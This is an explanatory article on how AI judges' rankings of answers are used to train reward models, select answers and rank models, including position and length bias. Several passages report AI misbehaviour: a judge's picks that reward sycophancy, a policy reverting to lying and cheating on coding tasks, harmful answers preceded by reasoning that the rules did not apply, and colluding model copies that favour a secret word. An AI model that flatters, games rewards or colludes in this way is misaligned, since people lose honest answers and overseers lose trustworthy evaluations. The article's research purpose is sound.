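As the weight rises, the pick changes from the refusal to the cautious answer, then to the full one. The developer doesn't collect new picks, because the rubric scores stay the same and only their weighted sum changes. Gaebler and colleagues also tried infinite weights. With these, the reward model first keeps only the answers with the best score on the chosen item, then uses everything else to choose among them.

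For every setting, they took the highest-scoring answer to each fine-tuning prompt (about 1,000 per topic), added some general instruction data and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the policy. They then tested each fine-tuned copy on its own answers to new prompts.

Gemma graded rubric items about 2.35 million times, more than 700 times for every pick, because every answer in the fitting and fine-tuning sets needed 89 grades. A developer with only a few concerns could use a much shorter rubric, but would have no direct control over behaviour it leaves out.

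### What happened when the weights changed

The political experiment used questions on 25 groups of topics, seven of which the researchers kept out of training. They raised the weight on conservative argument and lowered the weight on liberal argument by the same amount. As the change grew, all three policies moved towards conservative positions, including on excluded topics such as abortion and guns. GPT-5.6 Luna, which wasn't used in the training, rated the answers by which side of American politics would like them better. The policies covered about as wide a range as the existing models the researchers tested, and Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of the existing models' range.

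On harmful requests, a higher weight on helpfulness made all three policies more helpful and more harmful, including for kinds of harm absent from training. The weight lets a developer set the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness more precisely than a sentence in a constitution can, but it doesn't improve the trade-off between them.

The two controls were largely independent. Changing the political weights had little effect on harmfulness, but a higher weight on helpfulness made some policies more liberal, especially the version of Gemma with strongly conservative weights. Scores on knowledge and instruction-following tests stayed broadly stable across the settings, though some fine-tuned policies scored lower than the models did before fine-tuning.

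The sycophancy result matters most for anyone who relies on a judge's picks, because it shows that including a principle in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the picks follow it. Claude's constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, and Gemma had the whole document in its prompt. Yet the weight on sycophancy fitted to Gemma's picks was positive, so an answer that bent towards the user's opinion had better odds of winning than an otherwise identical answer that didn't. The weight was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS, in line with the constitution, so the same document can lead to opposite incentives with different judges.

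A single weight can mislead because rubric items overlap. When two items rise and fall together, a fitted model can give one a positive weight that belongs to the other. Gemma also did the grading, so errors in its sycophancy scores affect the weight too. But whatever the cause, the policy still has the incentive, because it learns from the reward as fitted. An ordinary reward model trained on Gemma's rankings could have contained the same incentive without anyone noticing.

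To correct it, the researchers subtracted a penalty for changing the assessment in either direction, because penalizing only agreement with the user could have taught the policy to contradict people. They then measured how much a policy's rating of the same text differed between users who said they liked it and users who said they disliked it. The difference shrank substantially in all three policies. It also shrank for written arguments, although training had used only poems and mathematical solutions. Some sensitivity to the user's opinion remained, partly because the grading was imprecise. Even with a large penalty, a sycophantic answer can be selected if the grader has given it a low sycophancy score.

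The researchers also fitted a version in which desirable behaviours couldn't receive negative weights and undesirable ones couldn't receive positive weights. The picks still determined how much each item mattered, and the results were similar. This is a sensible default for a developer with a constitution and an imperfect judge, since it prevents the most obvious contradictions without anyone having to find them first.

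The last experiment deliberately added a bias. The judge ranked two job recommendations for a person whose name suggested a gender. One job was in an occupation where at least 90% of workers are women, and the other was in one where at most 10% are. The researchers then flipped a growing share of the preferences that went against the stereotype, until every preference matched it. As the bias grew, policies trained with ordinary neural reward models recommended stereotypical jobs more often, and with GPT-OSS the bias spread to film recommendations. Policies trained with the rubric-based reward recommended stereotypical jobs at nearly the same rate throughout.

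The rubric is more stable because it can't express this bias. Its discrimination item records whether the answer changes when the grader removes the person's gender, but not which gender benefits, so no weight on that item can favour "nurse for a woman" over "nurse for a man". The comparison also favours the rubric, because the researchers fitted the rubric-based model to 200 biased pairs together with the unaltered rankings from the other three experiments, whereas they fine-tuned the neural models on 400 biased pairs alone. Part of the rubric's stability may come from the additional clean data. The drawback of this protection is that a reward model that can't represent a distinction also can't learn it when it's legitimate.

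Gaebler and colleagues list several limits to their work. They changed only a few of the rubric's dimensions, and others may be harder to control or may interact more. The method depends on the quality of the rubric and the accuracy of the grades. Behaviours missing from the rubric can become substitute targets for training. The policy learned from fixed sets of answers, so the experiments don't show what happens when it generates new answers during training and can search for ones that the reward model overrates. They add that making a reward interpretable doesn't settle whose values a model should have.

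The fixed sets also made the task easier because they were designed to contain strongly conservative, strongly liberal and mixed answers, so there was always a suitable one to select. A developer who raises a weight and then chooses among a policy's ordinary answers may find that all eight are much alike. The researchers also trained each setting only once, so small differences between settings could be due to chance.

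### Putting the judge in the training loop

A judge such as RewardAnything compares a whole group of answers and scores each one, so a developer can use its scores directly as rewards in GRPO. In a case study, Yu and colleagues used RewardAnything to align a language model, guiding the rewards only with written principles and without retraining the judge for the task. They report significant improvements in safety, helpfulness and response quality. One case study is not enough to establish how well this works with more unusual principles, on which judges are also more likely to make mistakes.

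In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell and colleagues used a ranking as one part of a larger reward. They trained policies to follow whatever principles the prompt contains. The policy drafts an answer, considers it against the principles, and either keeps it or writes a critique and a new version. For each training prompt, the researchers drew a set of principles at random from a pool of 125, so that the policy couldn't just memorise one constitution.

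GRPO used groups of four. A GPT model read the four final answers in one prompt and ranked them by the principles, with ties allowed. A program converted each rank into a reward:

reward = 1 − 2 × (rank − 1) / (n − 1)

For four answers this gives 1, 1/3, −1/3 and −1. For each answer, the judge also compared the policy's draft with an answer from the frozen original model, and the revision with the draft. Winning either comparison earned a reward, and winning both earned a bonus. The policy was also rewarded for the correct format and penalised for excessive length. The ranking, each pairwise comparison, the bonus and the format reward all had a weight of 0.2.

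The comparison with the original model measures the policy against something outside the group, which only partly solves the problem of the uniformly bad group. If all four drafts lose to the original model and differ only in rank, losing changes their rewards by the same amount, and GRPO removes that change when it subtracts the mean. The advantages are then 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, the same as if all four had won.

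The outside comparison matters when some answers pass it and others don't. Suppose the top-ranked answer wins both pairwise comparisons, while the other three drafts lose to the original model and their revisions only tie with the drafts. With the published weights, the advantages become 1.71, −0.33, −0.57 and −0.81. The ranking alone would have encouraged the second-best answer, but it now counts as below average because its draft was worse than the answer from the policy before training.

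The researchers trained five policies with 7 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on 16 principles held out of training. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the trained policies' answers to those of the original models, prompted with the same principles, with win rates of 82.5% to 94.7% (counting a tie as half a win). People who compared a smaller set of answers from one of the policies also favoured the trained version. The answers also became longer after training, which can sway a judge. The trained version of one 7-billion-parameter policy also beat the Constitutional AI model built with DPO, with a win rate of about 77%. Only one of those two policies had learned to revise its answers, so the result compares the methods as a whole and doesn't isolate the effect of using rankings instead of pairs.

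For one policy, Tulu 3 8B, the researchers separated the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the fine-tuning before it. After fine-tuning alone, the policy beat the original model 78.2% of the time. Adding GRPO raised this to 94.7% with the GPT judge and 89.2% with the untrained Tulu model as the judge. These gains come from all parts of the reward together, so they don't show how much the ranking contributed.

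The same test also helps show whether a judge should come from the same family as the policy. Malik and colleagues found that reward models which output only a number train a policy badly when they start from a different model than the policy does. Here the judge from another family did better than the policy's own base model. The GPT judge was probably also far more capable, which may have outweighed any mismatch, but the result shows that verdicts from an unrelated model can train a policy well.

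In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained GPT-OSS 20B with a reward based on judging each answer singly instead of comparing answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each answer against a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses. The original model didn't have the last two preferences, which made it easy to see whether the policy had learned them. The researchers first fine-tuned the policy on synthetic documents about the rules and on answers that followed them, then used the reward for 60 steps of GRPO.

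Afterwards, the policy almost always chose the listed cheeses and the American company. But its rate of lying on factual questions fell during the two fine-tuning stages, then returned almost to its original level after the stage with the judge, although honesty was one of the five rules. This may be because a judge reading a single answer can't tell whether a false statement is a lie or a mistake. For much the same reason, Gaebler and colleagues had to generate a second answer to detect sycophancy.

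Khursheed and colleagues then tested whether the effect of the training would last under a reward that worked against it. They rewarded the policy for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems and penalised it for answering the same requests in plain form. For the original GPT-OSS 20B, the share of harmful answers to these maths problems rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The policies trained on the constitution reached 60% in the same number of steps, and after 120 steps they were about level with the original model.

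In another version, the constitution judge supplied the reward on some of the other prompts throughout this training. That slowed the change, but the harmful share still reached 65% after 120 steps. In a similar experiment, the policy could pass coding tasks by cheating, and mixing in the constitution reward didn't reduce the cheating. So a judge with good principles protects only weakly against a bad reward elsewhere in the same training run. A developer who uses several sources of reward has to check each one against the constitution.

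Reasoning that the rules didn't apply also preceded 92% of the harmful answers from the policies trained on the constitution, compared with 34% of those from the original model after the same harmful training. In one case, the reason given was that the weapon was "just a small weapon". Putting the constitution back into the prompt didn't bring the trained policies' refusals anywhere near the earlier level.

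## How do the picks select an answer or a model?

A developer can also use a judge's picks without training anything, to choose which of several answers a user receives or which of several finished models is better.

### Choosing an answer at run time

Suppose a policy answers 40% of questions correctly and writes four independent answers to each. The probability that all four are wrong is 0.6⁴, or 13%, so at least one is right for 87% of questions. If the judge picks a right answer for 80% of those, the user gets a right answer 0.87 × 0.8 = 70% of the time instead of 40%.

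Even a perfect judge couldn't exceed 87%, because every answer to the other 13% of questions is wrong. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) states this limit formally and notes that only generating better candidate answers can raise it. With eight answers, the limit in the example rises to 98%. But the judge has a longer list to read, and if its success rate fell from 80% to 70%, the user would get a right answer 69% of the time, slightly less often than with four.

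The assumption of independent answers is also optimistic. A policy could be right 40% of the time because it always solves the same 40% of questions, and then extra answers would never help. Real policies fall between independence and this extreme. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) had the small model Qwen3-1.7B write eight solutions to each problem from two maths contests. On one contest, HMMT 2025, a single solution was right 25% of the time. If the solutions were independent, 90% of the problems would have had at least one right solution, but only 53% did.

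To compare judges on different lists, Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, uses recovery, the share of the possible gain that a judge achieves:

recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (perfect choice − random choice)

In the example with four answers, this is (69.6 − 40) / (87.0 − 40), or 63%. Applied to the two maths contests, the formula gives:

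| Judge | AIME 2024 | Recovery | HMMT 2025 | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 48.8% | 14% | 26.7% | 6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained to select | 65.0% | 80% | 36.3% | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 65.8% | 83% | 38.8% | 49% |
| Perfect choice | 70.0% | 100% | 53.3% | 100% |

The untrained small judge was barely better than chance. After reinforcement learning that rewarded it for picking a correct solution, it did nearly as well as a judge almost five times its size. But the trained judge recovered only half as much of the possible gain on the harder contest as on the easier one, so how much a judge recovers on one task poorly predicts how much it will recover on another. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so small differences in the table mean little.

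*GenSelect* (Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, suggests that judging answers can be a better use of computing time than writing more of them. QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter model, was tested on 256 competition problems. With 16 solutions and 16 judgements per problem, it reached 71.9% accuracy, compared with 68.0% when the researchers took the most common final answer from 32 solutions. In another test, QwQ chose among 64 solutions by knockout. Comparing 16 solutions at a time gave the same accuracy as comparing two at a time, 72.1%, but needed five judgements per problem instead of 63.

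Taking the most common answer only works when answers can match exactly, which essays and advice almost never do. It also fails when a question has several right answers. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) uses cause-and-effect problems of this kind. In that paper, 51.8% of the lists of eight answers contained a right one. A language-model judge picked a right answer in 27.4% of all cases, a reward model in 30.5%, and a program that checked the reasoning by formal rules in 42.1%. Where a program can check the answers, it should do so before the judge picks.

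A judge may also do well because it solves the question itself and then looks for the answer that matches its own. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) points out that beating a majority vote doesn't show whether a judge did this or was skilled at comparing the answers. If a judge succeeds mostly by solving the question, the developer could have it write the answer instead of choosing from a list.

Landesberg's main finding is that developers can overestimate how well a judge will select answers if they test it by its correlation with reference scores across all prompts. GPT-5 scored answers to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but only 0.27 within single prompts. When it had to choose among four answers to the same prompt, it recovered only 21% of the possible gain. Some prompts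 get good answers from every model and others get poor ones, so a judge whose scores reflect this difference will agree with the reference scores even if it can't tell the four answers apart. GPT-5 also gave the same score to both answers in two thirds of the pairs.

Other judges did better. On 500 of the prompts, GPT-5.2 recovered 69% and Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 48%. These figures are approximate because the reference scores, which came with the dataset, are imperfect. A developer who plans to use best-of-n should measure recovery on lists from the actual policy, since a judge can have high overall agreement and still choose barely better than random.

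### Choosing the answer closest to a target

Users can also want different things from the same list. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, address this with few-shot comparative regression, which they published in August 2025. The user's wishes form a target, with a value from 0 to 1 for each of several attributes, such as helpfulness or verbosity. For each attribute, a language model reads a definition, the question, all the responses and five similar examples with known scores. It writes a sentence of reasoning and a score for every response. A program then picks the response whose scores s are closest to the target values t:

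distance = √((s_1 − t_1)² + (s_2 − t_2)² + …)

Suppose a user wants a helpful but brief answer, so the target is 1 for helpfulness and 0 for verbosity. One response scores 0.9 on both, and another scores 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.2 for verbosity. Their distances from the target are 0.91 and 0.36, so the program picks the second. For a user who wants detail, the target for verbosity is 1 and the distances become 0.14 and 0.85, so the program picks the first. The program reuses the same scores for both users, much as Gaebler and colleagues' reward model does when a developer changes its weights.

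The main difference from asking a judge directly for the best answer is that the model only measures the responses, and the choice comes from the formula. When Adams and colleagues described a target in words and asked the model to choose, it did poorly on targets that called for low values, because it still tended to pick helpful and moral responses.

The tests used 336 questions from the Moral Integrity Corpus (MIC) and 500 from HelpSteer2, two datasets that people had labelled. MIC has questions from the forum AskReddit with chatbot replies, labelled for six moral values such as care, fairness and loyalty. HelpSteer2 has two responses to each prompt, labelled for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The table shows how often each method picked the response closest to the target according to the human labels, averaged over 60 random targets for MIC and 50 for HelpSteer2.

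| Dataset | Model | Asking directly | Comparative regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIC | Llama, 3 billion parameters | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| MIC | Llama, 70 billion parameters | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama, 3 billion parameters | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama, 70 billion parameters | 57.2% | 68.4% |

Guessing between two responses is right 50% of the time, so only the last result is a large improvement. An ordinary reward model and a model that received no target both performed at about chance on average, as expected, since neither had information about what the user wanted. Kaleido, a model trained to judge whether a text supports a given value, did only slightly better. Adding worked examples to the direct request didn't help, which suggests that the gain comes from scoring each attribute separately.

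With the small Llama model on HelpSteer2, the method took about 380 seconds per question, compared with 13 seconds for asking directly. That is too long for a single user waiting for a reply, but the same scores can be reused for every possible target, so the computing time matters less when many users with different wishes ask the same question.

The tests also leave some doubt about practical use. Random targets include combinations that few people would want, such as a helpful response with many errors. HelpSteer2 has at most two responses per prompt, so it can't be used to test how the method handles longer lists. The distance formula also penalises a response for exceeding the target. If the target for correctness is 0.75, a response that scores 1 is as far from it as one that scores 0.5. Setting the target to 1 avoids this problem for any attribute that users can't have too much of.

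### Ranking finished models with EigenBench

A judge that is unreliable on single prompts can still rank two models correctly over many prompts, but only if its mistakes are random. If it picks the better model's answer 55% of the time, that model's share of the picks over 1,000 prompts will typically be about three standard errors above an even split.

Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, use this kind of averaging to measure how well models fit a constitution. In their method, which dates from September 2025, the models being ranked are also the judges. It works as follows:

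1. Two models answer the same scenario without seeing the constitution.
2. A judge from the same group of models reads the constitution and writes a reflection on each answer.
3. The judge compares the two answers on each criterion in the constitution and may declare a tie. It does this with the answers in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as a tie.
4. A version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties turns the verdicts into a score for every model in the eyes of every judge.
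5. These scores give T_ij, the estimated probability that judge i would pick model j's answer as the best if it read answers from all the models.
6. The final score t_j is an average of these probabilities in which better-scoring models count for more as judges:

t_j = t_1 T_1j + t_2 T_2j + … + t_N T_Nj

The formula looks circular, since the scores depend on themselves. The program starts with equal weights, calculates the scores, uses them as the new weights and repeats this until they stop changing. In this invented example, each row shows how one judge's picks would be distributed:

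| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Judge B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Judge C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Simple average | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Final score | 0.425 | 0.325 | 0.250 |

B and C tie in the simple average, but most of C's share comes from its own verdicts. The other judges rate C poorly, so its verdicts count for less and B ranks above C.

The weighting assumes that a model which follows the constitution well is also good at judging whether answers follow it. Chang and colleagues find this plausible for kindness but note that a plainspoken model may be no better than others at recognising plain speech. The weighting also favours the majority's reading of a constitution, which may not be the one its author intended.

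EigenBench uses pairwise comparisons, so step 5 can only estimate how often judge i would pick model j from a full list. With a listwise judge, we could measure this directly as the share of lists in which judge i picks model j.

The researchers ranked eight models using about 30,000 comparisons on 1,000 AskReddit questions. On the Elo scale they used, an average model gets 1500, and a lead of 400 points means a tenfold higher underlying score. For a constitution about universal kindness, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1551 and Llama 4 Maverick last with 1435, so Gemini's underlying score was about twice Llama's. The models' ratings of themselves gave a very different order. Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest rating for kindness but came third in the ranking, while Grok 4 gave itself the highest possible rating and came sixth.

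Newer versions have replaced most of those models, so two other results matter more for developers. When Chang and colleagues gave five models five different personas through the prompt, the persona explained 79% of the variation in scores and the model 21%. Developers should therefore compare models with the system prompt their product will use. The method also detected the effect of training. Llama 3.1 8B scored 1426 on a constitution about being loving, and a version fine-tuned on that constitution scored 1573. The original model scored 1579 with the constitution in its prompt, so fine-tuning had no advantage over prompting by this measure.

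To check the method against known answers, the researchers applied it to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, without giving the judges the solutions. The resulting ranking of 15 models differed from their ranking by true accuracy on 12 of 105 pairs. It was least reliable near the top, where the third most accurate model came eighth.

They also compared the judges with seven people, including some of the paper's authors. People's scores differed more from one another than from the models' scores. The average distance was about 0.37 between two people and 0.3130 between a person and a model. The paper gives the first figure as 0.3133 because it includes each person's distance from themselves, which is zero. People may have differed more from one another because each judged only about 50 scenarios, which makes their scores noisy.

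The tests of robustness gave mixed results:

- *Scenarios.* Among five models judged on kindness, Grok 4 rose from fourth place to second when the scenarios came from conversations with chatbots instead of AskReddit, and Claude 4 Sonnet fell from second to third.
- *Wording.* Five models each wrote a constitution from the same ten conservative principles. A model's score varied across the five versions by a standard deviation of at most 16 points, and no model gained from having written the text. But in the main ranking for conservatism, six of the eight models were within 24 points of one another, so a change of wording could easily reorder them.
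- *Other models.* Adding two models to a group of four changed the scores of the original four by at most 23 points.
- *Collusion.* The researchers added up to five copies of a model told to use a secret word and to favour answers containing it. The copies' scores rose quickly as their number grew, though the scores of the three honest participants changed little relative to one another. A developer should therefore control which models take part.

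### From picks to a ranking with uncertainty

If every list contains an answer from every model, the simplest ranking counts how often each model wins. Suppose a judge reads 400 lists with answers from three models and picks A 160 times, B 150 times and C 90 times. With wins w_A and w_B, an approximate 95% interval for the logarithm of A's advantage over B is

log(w_A / w_B) ± 1.96 × √(1/w_A + 1/w_B)

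This gives 0.06 ± 0.22, an interval that includes zero, so B could be the better model. A and B are clearly ahead of C. The ranking should therefore put A and B in places 1 to 2 and C in third. If the shares stayed the same, it would take about 4,800 lists to show that A is better than B.

When different lists contain different models, simply counting picks favours models that were compared with weak ones. A Plackett–Luce model can correct for this. *Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons* (Yeung, Kaiser and Radicchi, 2025) found that such a model predicted new results better when fitted to whole lists than when fitted to pairs taken from the same lists.

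Developers often estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap: they draw prompts at random from the test set, with repeats, and recalculate the scores many times. Each drawn prompt should keep all its picks, because picks on the same prompt aren't independent. The usual bootstrap works for scores but can fail for ranks when models are close (Chandra and Xie, 2025, *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets*). For ranks, it is safer to find intervals for the differences between models' scores, adjusted for the number of comparisons, and then count how many models are clearly better or worse than each one. *Ranking Inferences Based on the Top Choice of Multiway Comparisons* (2022) develops intervals for ranks when the data contain only the winner of each list. All these intervals account only for sampling error, so if the judge is biased, more lists will give a narrower interval around the wrong ranking.

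Neighbouring training checkpoints often write nearly identical answers, which split the picks between them, as also happens when a developer fits a reward model. Suppose two new checkpoints both beat the old model on the same 60% of prompts. In lists of three, the new checkpoints split those wins and get 30% each, so the old model appears to be the best with 40%. Full rankings would reveal the mistake, since both checkpoints rank above the old model in 60% of the lists. Comparing each checkpoint with the old model separately would also work.

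### A winner that sometimes fails badly

Chang and colleagues describe their score as a measure of average alignment and distinguish it from tests for rare, catastrophic failures. Counts of picks are also averages, so a rare, serious failure barely changes them. Suppose a model wins 700 of 1,000 lists, and in two of the 300 it loses, it tells the user how to drug a neighbour's dog. Each of those answers counts as one loss, the same as an answer that was slightly too long. If the model had won both lists, its share would have risen only from 70.0% to 70.2%. In a million similar conversations, it would give about 2,000 such answers.

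The test might also miss the failure entirely. If a model badly breaks a principle once in 1,000 prompts on average, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no example. If the test finds no failures, the failure rate could still be up to about 0.3%.

A developer should therefore test each model separately on principles it must never break, using prompts designed to provoke violations, and have a pointwise judge count the violations. The developer can then exclude models with more violations than a set limit and use the picks to rank the rest.

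## What besides the principles decides the pick, and can a trained model exploit it?

A judge's pick can depend on an answer's position in the list, its length, its formatting and whose writing it resembles. For training, it matters most whether the policy controls the feature that the judge favours. If the judge favours long answers, the policy can learn to write longer ones. If the judge favours the first answer and the developer shuffles the list, the picks become noisier, but the policy can't exploit the bias because it doesn't choose where its answers appear.

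### Position in the list

A judge has position bias if it treats the same answer differently depending on where the answer appears in the list. In randomly shuffled lists of n answers, each position should contain the winner 1/n of the time. The bias at a position is the share of picks it receives minus 1/n. *BayesBench* (2026) uses the same measure for multiple-choice questions.

The size of the position bias varies widely between judges. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) reports 15,000 rankings of five answers each. An answer was ranked first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, depending on its position, which is close to the 20% expected without bias. In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) had a much smaller judge, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL-4B, pick the best of three or four images for 300 prompts about everyday life in ten countries. It picked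 the first image in 48.8% of its judgements, compared with 27.8% expected by chance. When Seo showed the same images in three different orders, the pick changed for 59.7% of the prompts.

These averages can hide instability. A judge that favours the answer listed first on half of all prompts and the one listed last on the other half has no overall lean, yet many of its picks still depend on the order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found a similar problem in judges that score each answer separately by a rubric. Reordering only the rubric's list of possible scores changed the top answer on 15 to 41% of prompts. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the smallest average lean, the top answer changed on 21 to 38% of prompts. Scoring answers separately therefore doesn't remove position bias, because the prompt still lists the possible scores in some order.

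Reasoning helps reduce position bias. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models about 14,000 exam questions with four options each. They put the correct option first in every question, then second, and so on, and measured the gap between each model's best and worst accuracy across the four positions.

| Model | Gap when answering directly | Gap when told to think step by step |
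|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 points | 5.1 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 points | 2.9 points |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 points | 1.5 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 points | 3.6 points |

Models in a thinking mode, which reason at length before answering, were nearly immune. Results were worse in other languages. In Chinese, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points even when it was told to think step by step. Worked examples could also widen the gap. With five in the prompt, Qwen3-1.7B's gap grew to 56.9 points when it answered directly.

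The gaps in the table probably understate position bias for lists written by a single policy. Exam questions have one correct option, but a judge often has to choose between answers of similar quality. According to a survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest when the answers are close. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that picks also moved towards the start of the list as the number of options grew, especially with small models. This shift followed the order of the options rather than their number labels, so relabelling the answers wouldn't remove it.

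How the judge gives its verdict also affects the pick. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared several ways of getting a ranking from a list and found the most position bias when the judge wrote the ranking directly, and the least when it went through an intermediate step. With pairs of answers, however, judges that gave no reasoning had fewer extreme reversals when the answers swapped places. This is probably because reasoning pushes a judge's probabilities towards 0 or 1, so when the order changes a verdict, it changes it completely.

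### Judging several orders and voting

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge the same list in several orders and combine the verdicts. Four answers have 24 possible orders, but four rotations (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC) are enough to put each answer in each position once. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) proves that this works for a list of any length.

The next table shows why it helps, using an invented judge. Without position bias, the judge would pick answers A, B, C and D with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Its bias adds 0.09 to the probability of whichever answer comes first, leaves the second unchanged, and subtracts 0.03 from the third and 0.06 from the fourth.

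| Order | A | B | C | D | Most likely pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.04 | A |
| BCDA | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.07 | B |
| CDAB | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.10 | A |
| DABC | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.19 | A |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | A |

A developer who used only the second order would probably get B. Voting over all four orders gives A three votes to one, and averaging the probabilities recovers the unbiased ones exactly. If a judge always picks the first answer, each answer gets one vote, and the tie correctly shows that the judge has contributed nothing.

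The recovery is exact only if position bias adds the same amount whatever the answer says. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) instead assumes that the bias adds to the logarithm of each answer's probability, and averages the logarithms. Neither assumption will hold perfectly if a judge relies on position mainly when it can't decide.

Rotation also leaves each answer with almost the same neighbours. B comes directly after A in three of the four rotations. If the two are equally good and the judge picks whichever of them comes first, A wins by three votes to one. *AnyJev Technical Report* points out this problem with neighbours and recommends sorting the answers by their text before rotating them. The same answers then always produce the same prompts, which makes the result reproducible, but some answers still get better neighbours than others.

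A different set of four orders does better: ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Each answer still takes each place once, and for any two answers, each now comes before the other in two orders and directly after it in one. Statisticians call this a balanced Latin square, and use it when the order of treatments could affect an experiment.

Voting across different orders of the same answers multiplies the text the reward model must process by the number of orders. With 400 words of shared text and 300 words per answer, judging a list of four answers once takes 1,600 words. Judging it in four orders takes 6,400, slightly more than the 6,000 needed to compare all six pairs once. At four orders per list, a training run with 32,000 lists would need 128,000 judgements.

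The benefit of this spending depends on the judge. In Seo's test, the average human rating of the picked images was 0.039 above that of a random choice, on a scale from 0 to 1. Voting over three orders raised this gain to 0.065. A perfect choice would have gained 0.199, so voting raised the judge's share of the possible gain from about 20% to 33%.

*Replacing Training with Memory* (Jeong, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit from combining several orders. Its judge chose among eight database queries written for the same question, and the chosen query returned the right result for 72.23% of 1,534 questions. Combining several orders, with a separate scoring model to break ties, raised this to 72.62%, or about six more questions, but used nearly five times as many tokens. The method shuffles only queries that return the same result and puts the most common results first, so it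 doesn't test full rotation. Because the judge leans towards queries listed early, this ordering also makes it lean towards the most common result, which helps when that result is usually right.

A developer can also discard lists on which the judge's pick changes with the order of the answers. Seo's judge made the same pick in all three orders for 121 of the 300 prompts, and its gain on these was 0.141. On the other 179 it did slightly worse than random choice. Requiring agreement with a second, weaker judge kept the bad picks, because both judges favoured early places and often agreed for that reason. With an 8-billion-parameter judge that had almost no position bias, the order test mostly discarded good picks. Developers therefore have to recheck a filter when they change judges.

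In training, position bias mainly wastes data if the answers are shuffled. Suppose a judge picks the first answer in 30% of shuffled lists and judges properly in the rest. The position-based picks favour no particular kind of answer, so they shrink the average training signal by 30% without changing which answers it favours. But if the program always orders the answers by something related to their content, the position-based picks can favour one kind of answer, such as the shortest when lists run from shortest to longest.

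### Length and style

The judges in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* preferred the longer answer in 53.7% of the 149,290 pairs implied by their rankings, which the paper calls a mild preference. Part of this preference may be justified, since longer answers can contain more of what the user needs.

A judge's small preference matters more in training than in ranking models, because it adds up over a training run while random errors cancel out. Suppose each list contains four long and four short answers, all equally good, and the 53.7% reflects only length. Over 32,000 lists, a long answer would then win about 17,200 times and a short one about 14,800. Random picking would almost never produce even a third of that gap.

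A judge that looks nearly perfect on ordinary chat may owe much of its score to answers whose style matches their quality. The clearest evidence comes from comparing two benchmarks. GPT-4o picked the better of two answers 96.1% of the time on RewardBench's ordinary chat questions, but 67.2% of the time on the chat part of RM-Bench, where style can mislead the judge (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *RIGHTDIFF*). InternLM2-7B-Reward, which outputs only a score, fell from 99.2% to 61.7%. The benchmarks also use different questions, so the whole drop can't be attributed to style.

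Yu and colleagues argue that developers can manage biases learned from preference data more directly by stating in a principle how the judge should evaluate answers. RewardAnything's result on RM-Bench is weak support, because training and a well-chosen principle both contributed to it. Their experiment with wording is better evidence, because only the principle changed, and the judge did best when the principle ranked correctness above detail and formatting.

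A principle works less reliably against a bias that the judge doesn't detect in its own picks. Claude's constitution discourages sycophancy, yet the reward that Gaebler and colleagues fitted to Gemma's picks favoured sycophantic answers. Length bias is easier to handle because a program can count words. Before relying on a principle to correct it, a developer can run the judge on the same lists with and without the principle and compare how often the longest answer wins. If the longest answer still wins much more often than it would if people picked, a hard limit on length is safer than another sentence in the prompt.

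### Familiar writing and a third answer

A judge may also prefer answers that resemble its own writing. Seo cites earlier work in which models that process images preferred their own captions. The effect isn't universal, since Claude 4 Sonnet underrated its own kindness in EigenBench.

A model's preference for its own answers is hard to measure without a third party. Suppose models X and Y judge the same 1,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer from X and one from Y. If X prefers its own answer in 58% of the pairs and Y prefers X's answer in 52%, the six-point gap could come from X favouring itself, Y favouring itself, or both. Human labels or several unrelated judges can show which. When ranking finished models, the easy solution is to ignore every verdict a model gives on its own answers.

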